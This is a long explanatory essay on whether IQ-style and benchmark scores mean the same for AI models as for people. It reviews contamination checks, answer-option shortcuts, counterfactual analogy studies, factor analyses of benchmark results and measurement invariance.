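Suppose a psychologist wants to predict how a person and a model, each with an IQ of 128, will do on a new visual test that correlates at 0.7 with the total score. The best guess for someone with that IQ is about 120, and a score below 90 would be very unlikely. This guess is sensible for the person but bad for the model, which scored 81 on visual tasks. A gap of 64 points between two indexes should occur in only about one person in a million, so the human data behind such predictions include almost no profiles like the model's.

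The conversion also assumes that the three indexes correlate as they do in people. If they were uncorrelated, an average of 123.7 would be much rarer and would convert to an IQ of 141 instead of 128. A model's own scores are not enough to determine which figure is appropriate. Either total can still describe the model's rank on the test as a whole, but predicting what the person or the model will do requires separate scores for each ability.

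A test battery can also miss a model's weakness in an ability it doesn't measure. The 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) didn't cover visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed.

Total scores also hide differences between current models, though the gaps are smaller. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on its own scale. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167).

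### What published scores leave out

People have 25 minutes for Mensa Norway's 35 puzzles, or 43 seconds each. Testers seldom report how long AI models take. Reddy recorded a model taking up to 62 seconds to answer a matrix problem, and at that rate the Mensa test would take 36 minutes. A time limit for models would be hard to interpret, because the same model runs faster on better hardware, but testers could at least publish the time or the amount of computing the model used.

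Many reports also omit the number of runs. Lott gave the test twice in 2024, and by April 2025 Tracking AI was averaging seven runs. Setting the temperature to zero, as in the UC Irvine study, makes scores vary less but also hides how much they would vary in ordinary use. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google test that measures consistency directly, using questions that are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues, who built the test, found that the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

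Averaging more runs doesn't remove the luck in the choice of puzzles. Suppose a model solves 25 of 35 puzzles, and the 35 are a random sample of all the puzzles the test makers could have written. The standard error is then √(35 × 0.71 × 0.29), or about 2.7 puzzles. At three IQ points a puzzle, that is 8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 16 points either way. The standard error of a full Wechsler IQ is only 3 points. Headlines also tend to feature the top model on a long list, whose score was probably raised somewhat by luck.

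A missing or outdated norm group can shift every score in the same direction. The UC Irvine team used a test from 1996. If the Flynn effect continued at its twentieth-century rate, norms from that year inflated scores by about eight points by 2024, and the highest estimate of 131 would be about 123 compared with people in 2024. The correction would be smaller wherever the rise in scores has slowed.

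## High scores reached without the ability being tested

Block's machine with a list of 36 answers was a thought experiment, but since the 1960s programmers have written real programs that do well on intelligence-test questions and can do almost nothing else. Language models are much more general, so it is harder to tell how they reach their answers. Researchers look for clues by altering the questions, hiding parts of them or checking whether they were in the model's training data.

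### A program for geometric analogies

In *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, Evans (1964) described ANALOGY, a program for answering questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?" Some of the problems came from an American test for college freshmen.

In one problem, figure A is a dot above a triangle with a rectangle inside it. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. ANALOGY splits each figure into objects and works out how the objects relate. It then writes a rule that turns A into B: remove the top object and put the inner one to the left of the outer one. Next, it drops details from the rule until the rule also turns C into one of the answer figures. If several rules remain, ANALOGY chooses the one that keeps the most detail.

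Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 problems on such a test. The median for college-preparatory students was 17 in ninth grade and 20 in twelfth. The program's method is legitimate, since it finds a rule and applies it. But Evans described every figure by hand as a list of coordinates, so the program never had to process a picture. It could also solve only this type of problem, while a student who gets 17 right can also read a story and learn algebra.

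### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, covered more types of question with a much simpler program. It was an undergraduate project of about 960 lines in the programming language Perl. The program searches a question for keywords. If it finds "what" or "which" together with "number" or "series", and the rest consists of digits, it treats the question as a number series and tries a few common patterns. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give these examples:

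| Series | Pattern | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 10, 13, 16 | Add 3 | 19 |
| 3, 6, 12, 24 | Double | 48 |
| 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 | Double and subtract 1 | 65 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 | Add the last two numbers | 21 |
| 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19 | Add the last two numbers, plus 2 | 32 |

The third series shows how little this requires. Neither the differences nor the ratios between neighbouring numbers are constant, so the first two patterns fail. The next pattern to try is "multiply by a and add b". The first three numbers give a = (9 − 5) ÷ (5 − 3) = 2 and b = 5 − 2 × 3 = −1. This rule also fits 17 and 33, so the answer is 2 × 33 − 1 = 65.

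For word puzzles, the program used a list of 25,143 words. To find two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", it can search the list until it finds that "de" makes a word with all three, without using the meanings of the words.

Sanghi and Dowe tried the program on 12 tests, most of them from a popular paperback by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and the rest mainly from websites. Its IQ scores ranged from 59 to 112.5 and averaged 96.27, with eight above 100. It did worst on tests that relied on language and general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe also helped it by retyping most of the questions in a format it could read and, for those it couldn't handle, such as picture puzzles, giving it the average score from guessing. These scores are therefore less trustworthy than a professionally measured IQ. But the program is a real example of something that can continue a number series about as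 well as an average adult and has no other reasoning ability.

A program can still score well on a test with more types of question without having the ability being tested. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2017), in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, surveyed about thirty programs and found very few that could take more than one kind of test. They also warned of a "big switch", a small program that recognises the type of question and passes it to a specialised routine. They proposed using software that generates new questions of many types, so that programmers can't prepare a routine for each one.

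### Detterman's challenge

After IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered to build a unique battery of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ. At the first of the challenge's two levels, programmers could supply data and then add algorithms to organise it. At the second, they had to supply all the algorithms before the data, and the computer had to organise the information by itself, as people do. In Detterman's view, only a computer that passed the second level could be called truly intelligent.

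Dowe and Hernández-Orallo answered that the Perl program had already passed tests its programmers hadn't seen, which is close to the second level. Psychologists could choose questions that the program fails, but programmers would then improve it and the psychologists would need new ones. A battery of questions chosen this way would test "humanity" rather than intelligence, as the distorted-letter tests on websites do. Besold and colleagues saw the same danger in a special test for machines.

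Language models fit the second level much better than the Perl program does, because developers choose a general learning algorithm first and training then organises the data. But the developers also choose the data, which can include thousands of practice puzzles. Detterman's rules, at least as he summarised them, don't forbid this.

### Finding the answer without reading the puzzle

Sometimes the correct answer can be worked out from the answer options alone. RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated matrix puzzles from 2019, had eight options per puzzle. The software made each wrong option by changing one feature of the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is a medium grey triangle. The wrong options might be a large grey triangle, a small grey triangle, a medium black triangle, a medium white triangle, and a medium grey square, circle and pentagon. Six of the eight shapes are medium,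 six are grey and five are triangles, so anyone who combines the most common features gets the right answer without looking at the matrix.

Sheng Hu and colleagues showed in 2021 that a neural network trained only on the answer options could solve over 90% of RAVEN's puzzles, when guessing would solve 12.5%. They repaired the data set by balancing the options. For example, two sizes, two shades and two shapes give eight combinations, and each feature appears in exactly half of them. On the repaired puzzles, networks that saw only the options did about as well as guessing.

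Hiding the question is a convincing test for this kind of shortcut, because a network that answers correctly without seeing the matrix can't have reasoned about it. But the test can't show that a network which does see the matrix uses it properly, or rule out other shortcuts.

Written tests have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) examined 18 problems in which the solver must choose which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third. In many of them, the correct story also matched the third almost sentence by sentence, while the wrong one did not. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove this similarity, GPT-4's accuracy seemed to fall more than people's did. The order of the answers also mattered. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 chose correctly in 16 of 18 cases when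 the right story came first but in only 11 when it came second.

### Changing the items and keeping the rule

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, matched or beat students on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind uses strings of letters, such as "If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" Most people answer ijkm. They invented another kind for the study, a grid of digits based on the rules of Raven's matrices.

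In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that GPT-3 had learned from similar puzzles on the internet. They gave it and 121 students an invented alphabet that begins x y l k w b, and asked them to move two places along the alphabet instead of one, so that xylk changes to xylb. The students still did well, but GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six problem types. The other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, don't require finding a new letter in the alphabet.

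Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with more alphabets, including some made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. The difference was smaller on harder problems, where people did badly too. Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit grids, either by replacing the digits with symbols or by moving the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner:

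| Digit grids | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 81% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Blank in a random position | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original grids but lower than them when the blank was moved, although it correctly located the blank in all nine checks.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To find the letter after k in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to locate k in the list, and language models were known to count badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to find the letters' positions and did about as well as people. Nobody had told it to do so or explained which rule to look for.

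This reply is persuasive for the alphabets, but some of the improvement may have come from extra reasoning rather than from code. GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning before answering when it had code, but had to give only the answer when it didn't. Counting also doesn't obviously explain the moved blank.

A later study separated the two skills more carefully. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave the same simple analogies in three alphabets to adults, to children aged seven to nine and to four models from 2024:

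| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models scored higher than the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four scored lower than the children with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models to name the symbol one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, so trouble with counting doesn't explain why its analogies got worse. Llama 3.1 did badly with the symbols on both tasks, so trouble with counting might explain its poor analogies.

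### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, the newest experiment of this type, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. They tested nine models, most of them from 2025 or 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

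The nine models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually switched to the plain answer, so newer models don't all have this weakness to the same degree. Because Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, the results don't show how often the same models would notice the change with that mode on.

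A different approach is to ask for the rule as well as the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using simple puzzles based on coloured grids. When the grids were in text form, the best models often gave correct answers but stated rules based on surface features, and they stated the intended rule less often than people did. Asking for the rule can reveal a shortcut that the score doesn't show, but models and people don't always state the rule that produced their answer.

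People also take shortcuts. Stevenson and colleagues note that young children who find an analogy hard fall back on association. When asked "Dog is to doghouse as chicken is to what?", they may say "egg". Adults who can't work out a matrix often eliminate unlikely options and guess from the rest, and practice raises their scores. But the people in the norm group and in the studies of school and work used these shortcuts too, so the known correlations already include their effect. Those correlations may not apply to a model that gets the same score through other shortcuts.

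### How researchers detect contamination

Altered items matter most when a model may have memorised the originals. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data includes test items or their answers. The most direct check is to search the training data for the items, but developers seldom publish that data, and a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations.

Outsiders can instead look for signs that a model has memorised the test questions. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which would be very unlikely unless they had seen them before. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which is good evidence that memory affected the answers.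 Failing to continue a riddle is much weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen it, since the model may remember the solution but not the wording.

Another way to check whether a model was trained on a test is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the items in their published order and in random orders. If the model was not trained on the test, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable of 100 orders. This check requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

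Asking a model about a test is a less useful way to check whether the test was in its training data. Webb and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, but Hodel and West considered it weak evidence because the answers are ambiguous. When Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for examples of letter-string problems, it gave some, but ChatGPT had more training data than GPT-3, so GPT-3's data may not have included such problems.

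Preventing contamination is more reliable than detecting it. Tracking AI tries to prevent it by using unpublished puzzles, although a company could still keep the questions that testers send to its models. Cohere's *The IOL-AI Challenge* describes a stricter method. In 2026, AI models attempted the five individual problems of the International Linguistics Olympiad a month before the human contestants saw them. The models could not have memorised solutions from the event, but they could have been trained on problems from earlier years.

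### Getting easy questions right every time

A model can also have an ability and use it unreliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built the consistency test described earlier from 544 easy questions, in groups of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models succeeded at least once in every group. Their accuracy was 96–98% on a single try, but it fell to an average of 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%) when they had to answer every repeat and variant correctly.

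Random mistakes alone would produce much of that drop. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly and makes its mistakes at random gets four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), as would a person with the same error rate. The result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than GPT-4's fall from 81% to 48% when the blank moved. It matters more for practical use, because someone who relies on a model for a long series of simple steps needs all of them to be right.

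The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also limits the comparison with people. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to a human reader. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned about this kind of selection in their reply to Detterman. It suits a search for weak spots, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. It would be a poor basis for an IQ, because Kelly and colleagues did not also select questions that are hard for people and easy for machines.

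## Factor analyses of AI test results

People's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and since 2023 researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI models. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a subtest, correlate the scores across models, and work out how much of the variation a single factor can summarise. They have found a general factor that is usually stronger than the human one, but they disagree about what produces it.

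### From correlations to one factor

Suppose 50 models take five benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation, r. If the researcher rescales each benchmark so that its variance across the models is 1, the total variance is 5. The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Because the correlations are equal and positive, the best weights are also equal, so each is 1/√5.

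The plain sum of the five scores has a variance of 5 + 20r, because each benchmark contributes 1 and each of the ten pairs contributes 2r. The weights divide this by 5, which gives 1 + 4r. The first component's share of the total is therefore

share = (1 + 4r) ÷ 5

If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the total variance is (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. For five benchmarks, the share is 2.6 ÷ 5 = 52% at r = 0.4 and 4.28 ÷ 5, or about 86%, at r = 0.82. Completely unrelated benchmarks would still give 20%. If the correlations are unequal, putting their average into the formula gives the lowest share the first component can have. A high share is mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation, so it isn't separate evidence about what causes the correlations.

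Factor analysis, unlike principal component analysis, excludes variance specific to each benchmark, so the two methods can give very different percentages of variance explained. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) tested 83 models on eight tasks in Danish. One principal component explained 75% of the variance, but the first factor in a factor analysis of the same results explained 93%, most likely because the second figure counts only variance the tasks share. On four other leaderboards, the first factor explained 77% to 97%. For each of these four, at least one of two standard rules for choosing the number of factors indicated a second factor.

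### How strong the general factor is

The most careful study of this kind is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. They analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialised knowledge. The correlations between tests were all positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

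That percentage comes from a model in which the reading and knowledge tests also draw on a second factor, which accounts for some of the shared variance. By the formula above, a first principal component would explain at least (1 + 11 × 0.73) ÷ 12 = 75%. This figure is better for comparison with studies that used principal components.

Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. All 12 were in text, and the verbal subtests within the Wechsler scales correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60. The AI tests were also more reliable, with a median of 0.97 against an average of 0.88 for Wechsler subtests, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Dividing each correlation by the typical reliability of the tests gives 0.75 for the models and 0.63 to 0.68 for people on verbal tests. The models' scores still correlate more strongly, but the gap is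 much smaller than in the raw figures.

Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities from CHC theory below the general factor: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. That model did not fit the data and produced negative variances, which are impossible. Scores on law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so the data gave almost no basis for separating these kinds of knowledge.

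They called their factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure that it was intelligence. They thought there was a serious possibility that it was achievement, but they left the question open, so Krakauer is wrong to describe them as having concluded that the models show achievement. Their data could hardly have settled the question, because many of the tests covered things that people learn at school or in a profession, two of the three tests of fluid reasoning were mathematics questions, and none used matrices.

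A more recent paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), analyzes 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The team also gave ten models a set of new tests, including matrix puzzles presented as pictures. Scores on those puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. If that result held up, it would be an important difference from people, for whom a matrix test is one of the better single indicators of g. But even if all ten models were included, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.57 to 0.68.

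Researchers agree less about what lies below the general factor. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 models. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%, and the team interpreted these three as general ability, reasoning and programming. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the analysis with 32 benchmarks. Five components explained about 97% of the variance, but most had no clear topic. The broad human abilities in CHC theory are based on hundreds of data sets, and no similar body of evidence exists yet for models.

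### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer asked how the general factor changes as developers find new ways to build models. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 have scores on all five main benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science). Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

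Leaving out the science benchmark gave 22 models with complete scores, which Krakauer divided by release date:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in the last period. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all taken the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise.

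The fall to 64% is based on four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. To find out what chance alone produces, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removed any real relationship between the benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in one shuffle out of twenty. Chance would produce such a share more often with four models, so the result is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

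The paper also reports a variance of 1.88 for the second component in that period and treats this as a hint of a second factor, since a component with a variance above 1 accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. But four rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 4, so if the first component accounts for 64% of it, or 2.56, only 1.44 is left for all the others. The software probably divided by one less than the number of models when calculating the variances, and correcting for this gives 1.41. That is still above 1, but with only four models it is very weak evidence of a second factor.

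The fall from 92% to 80% rests on somewhat more data, and on five benchmarks the drop between the same two periods is larger, from 92% to 77%. Krakauer regards this as real divergence between models. It could be, but for any one pair of benchmarks, the difference between a correlation of 0.90 among eight models and one of 0.73 among seven could easily be due to chance. A narrow range of scores also lowers correlations, as it does in studies of hiring. Models released within a few months of each other may have similar overall ability, and once several of them score above 90% on a benchmark, their scores can differ only slightly. When Krakauer pooled the models and added them in order of release, the first component on four benchmarks explained more than 90% of the variance throughout.

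Krakauer's other argument for specialisation is that most correlations between benchmarks are negative once the first component has been removed. On five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the method itself forces the average below zero. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so after its removal each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero. The variance of that sum, which is 5 + 20r for standardised scores with an average correlation of r, must then also be close to zero, and this gives an r of about −0.25. Any five benchmarks with similar weights would show this apparent trade-off. The differences between pairs are more interesting, since competition mathematics still correlated positively with science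 (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

### What could produce the factor without a shared ability

Psychologists have several competing explanations of human g, some of which don't require a single cause. A general factor in AI test results could also have explanations with no close parallel in a sample of people.

One possible explanation for the correlations between benchmarks is model size. Models with more parameters, trained on more text, do better at almost everything, so all the benchmarks will correlate in a sample that mixes small and large models, even if size raises each score in a different way. Ruan and colleagues compared models from the same developer that differed mainly in scale, and found that the amount of computing used to train them accounted for over 90% of the variation in the first component within each such family.

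Kearns (2026), in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, removing the effect of parameter count lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and the variance of the first component by a fifth. The remaining correlations were about as strong as those between human mental tests, so parameter count explains part of the pattern but not most of it.

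The results of Ilić and Gignac point the same way. Their general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, and the tests had an average loading of 0.81 on it. A typical test should then correlate with size at 0.54 × 0.81 = 0.44. If size affects the tests only through the general factor, removing it would reduce their average correlation from 0.73 to

(0.73 − 0.44²) ÷ (1 − 0.44²) = 0.67

Kearns also argues that the single dominant factor is illusory. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns added parameter count to the analysis and rescaled the scores, two large factors appeared instead, with 41% and 36%. But rescaling alone produced almost the same split (41% and 37%), so controlling for size didn't cause it. The rescaling is sensible because it stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, where a few percentage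 points can represent a lot of progress. The two factors may also correlate with each other, as broad human abilities do, and in people such correlations are the reason researchers place g above those abilities.

Another of Kearns's experiments is evidence that the factor is not just parameter count. Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted how the best-scoring fifth of models would do on it. Predictions from parameter count alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for predictions from the other tasks using principal components and 1.16 using Kearns's own factors, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The scores on other tasks evidently contain information that parameter count does not. Some of it may concern other aspects of scale, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how much text they were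 trained on.

Release dates could also explain the correlations. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations for that reason alone. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, which accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation, and analysed what was left. On five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. This is good evidence that the general factor isn't just progress over time, though it comes from only 19 models.

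Many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of others, so their results are not independent. If a sample contained 50 copies of one weak model and 50 copies of a model that beat it on every test, all the correlations between tests would be 1, and the 100 results would look like overwhelming evidence even though they came from only two distinct models. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, first removing those with nearly identical scores and later those with similar names and the same number of parameters. Less strict versions of the procedure, which kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave much the same results. A model derived from another but given an unrelated name could still have remained in the sample.

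Common training data is the hardest explanation to test. Most models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and their developers try to score well on the same well-known benchmarks. A developer who adds more exam questions of every kind to the training data will raise many scores together, whether or not the model reasons better. None of these studies controlled for training data.

| Study | Models, tests | Control for size | Control for date | Related models |
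|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591, 12 | Measured only | No | Left out near-duplicates |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77, 8 | Compared within families | No | Kept 21 families |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156, 10 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Krakauer | 19, 5 | No | Yes | Used major releases only |
| Kearns | 4,395, 19 | Yes | No | Kept all |

No study in the table controlled for size, date and family relationships together. Controlling for each one separately leaves a substantial general factor, but the explanations overlap, since newer models also tend to have had more training. The separate reductions therefore can't be added up, and it is unknown how much of the factor would remain after all three controls.

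### General factors in animals

Researchers reported a general factor in mice, dogs, orangutans and deer before they reported one in AI models. *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (Burkart and colleagues, 2017) examines whether many species have such a factor, and discusses the old dispute over whether it causes the correlations between test scores or merely summarizes them.

Animal researchers borrowed the construct and the statistics from human psychology, but not the IQ scale. They choose tasks that suit the species and compare each animal with others of its kind. A high score on the general factor means that a dog did well compared with other dogs. Researchers don't convert that score to an IQ or compare the dog's results with human norms.

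Researchers could study AI models in the same way, but models, unlike dogs, don't form a natural population. A general factor found in 2024 might therefore not describe the models of 2026, even if the calculations were correct.

### What a general factor in AI would mean

If the factor still appears under better controls, it would justify combining benchmarks into a total score for some purposes and help people estimate how a model will do on a test it hasn't been given. Ruan and colleagues used benchmark results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict quite precisely how GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions, such as using software tools.

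A general factor describes how scores on different tests correlate, not how high they are. Suppose every model in a sample had answered 10% fewer questions correctly on every test, with no score falling to zero. The correlations and the factor would be the same, but the models would compare worse with people. Ilić and Gignac note that "artificial general intelligence" usually means AI that is about as capable as a person, whereas general intelligence in psychology is a pattern of correlations that appears among people of low ability as well as high.

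The general factor in AI test results also need not be the human g. Two groups can both have a strong general factor for different reasons. People differ in their genes, health and schooling, among other things, while models differ in size, training data and the methods their developers used. To compare the two factors, researchers would at least have to give people and models the same tests and check whether the loadings match, which none of these studies did. Even matching loadings would describe only how models differ from one another, not what happens inside any one of them. Borsboom made the same point about people.

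Finally, the factor scores are not measured relative to people. Krakauer converts each model's position on the first component to a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58, and two reasoning models share the top score. The scale doesn't show where an average adult would fall. Setting the mean to 100 and the standard deviation to 15 would make the scores look like IQs, but they would still compare models only with other models. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a score of 130 would mean that a model was two standard deviations above the average of 591 models from early 2024, half of which had about seven billion parameters or fewer.

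## Tests of whether scores mean the same in people and machines

A general factor in AI test results doesn't show that the tests measure the same ability in models as in people. Anyone who converts GPT-5.6's matrix score to an IQ of 136 and treats that as a level of ability assumes that the same number of correct answers indicates the same ability in a model as in a person. Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare men with women or native speakers with immigrants, and have statistical methods for checking this assumption. Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI models, mostly with questionnaires about personality and attitudes.

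### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if people with equal ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. The psychologist William Meredith published the standard definition in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X stands for the item scores, ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the ability, g for the group (not the general factor) and F for the distribution of scores. Once you know someone's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help you predict their scores. The groups can still have different averages. A mathematics test may be invariant if immigrants do worse on it because fewer of them have studied mathematics, but it isn't invariant if they do worse because they can't read the questions.

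In the one-factor model, every item has an intercept, a loading and an error, so researchers usually check invariance in stages:

| Level | What has to match | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which factor | The general structure of the test |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the ability relates to other things in each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average ability in the two groups |
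| Strict | Also the spread of the errors | Individual scores, with equal precision |

An IQ for a machine compares it with a human norm group, so it needs at least scalar invariance. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires this for comparing the average scores of people and language models. For items with only a few possible answers, Lin requires the equivalent condition on thresholds, the points on the underlying scale where the response changes from one answer to the next. Saying only that a model solved as many puzzles as a person with an IQ of 136 does not require any level of invariance.

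Two test-takers can get the same total even if their abilities differ. Suppose, for example, that a test has two subtests, matrices and vocabulary, and that in people each has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 2. If we ignore the errors, someone whose ability is ξ standard deviations above average gets a total of 20 + 4ξ. A total of 28 means that ξ is 2, which is an IQ of 130.

Now suppose that matrices work the same way in AI models but vocabulary has a loading of 6, perhaps because developers train the better models on far more text. A model's total is then 20 + 8ξ, and a total of 28 means that ξ is only 1:

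| | Matrices | Vocabulary | Total | Implied ability on the IQ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 14 | 14 | 28 | 130 |
| Model | 12 | 16 | 28 | 115 |

The human norm table would give both of them 130. A different intercept could have the same effect. If vocabulary had a loading of 2 in models but an intercept of 14, a model with an ability of 1 would again score 12 and 16. Researchers can't tell these two explanations apart from one model's results, so they need many models of differing ability. To place people and models on a common scale, they also need at least one subtest that works the same way in both groups, as matrices are assumed to do here.

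### People from different generations

Invariance can fail even between people from the same country. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined the Flynn effect in five intelligence tests and found that the gains between generations were not invariant, so higher ability can't account for the whole rise in scores. Some of it came from changes in how particular subtests work, as Flynn's example of the dog and the rabbit suggests.

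The finding means that the difference in IQ between the generations is a poor measure of how much ability changed, though ability may still have changed. Those generations had far more in common with each other than either has with a language model, so invariance between people and machines needs separate evidence.

### The argument against using human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the use of human tests to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but if the number is 0, nobody concludes that the robot has died.

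A test score may not mean the same thing in a machine as in a person for two reasons. The first is population mismatch. Test makers estimate loadings and intercepts from a particular group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and the estimates may not hold outside that group. The second is construct mismatch. Psychologists developed the idea of personality to describe how people with bodies and social lives differ from one another, and language models may differ in other ways. "Anxiety" might not describe anything in a model, and a trait that matters a great deal in models might have no human counterpart.

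Sühr and colleagues also object that many studies reporting human-like personalities in AI were almost certain to find them. On a personality test scored from 1 to 5, people's average scores in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that answered 4, "agree a little", to every item would average 3, which is within that range. Half the items are reverse-scored, so agreeing that one is talkative earns 4 points and agreeing that one is quiet earns 2.

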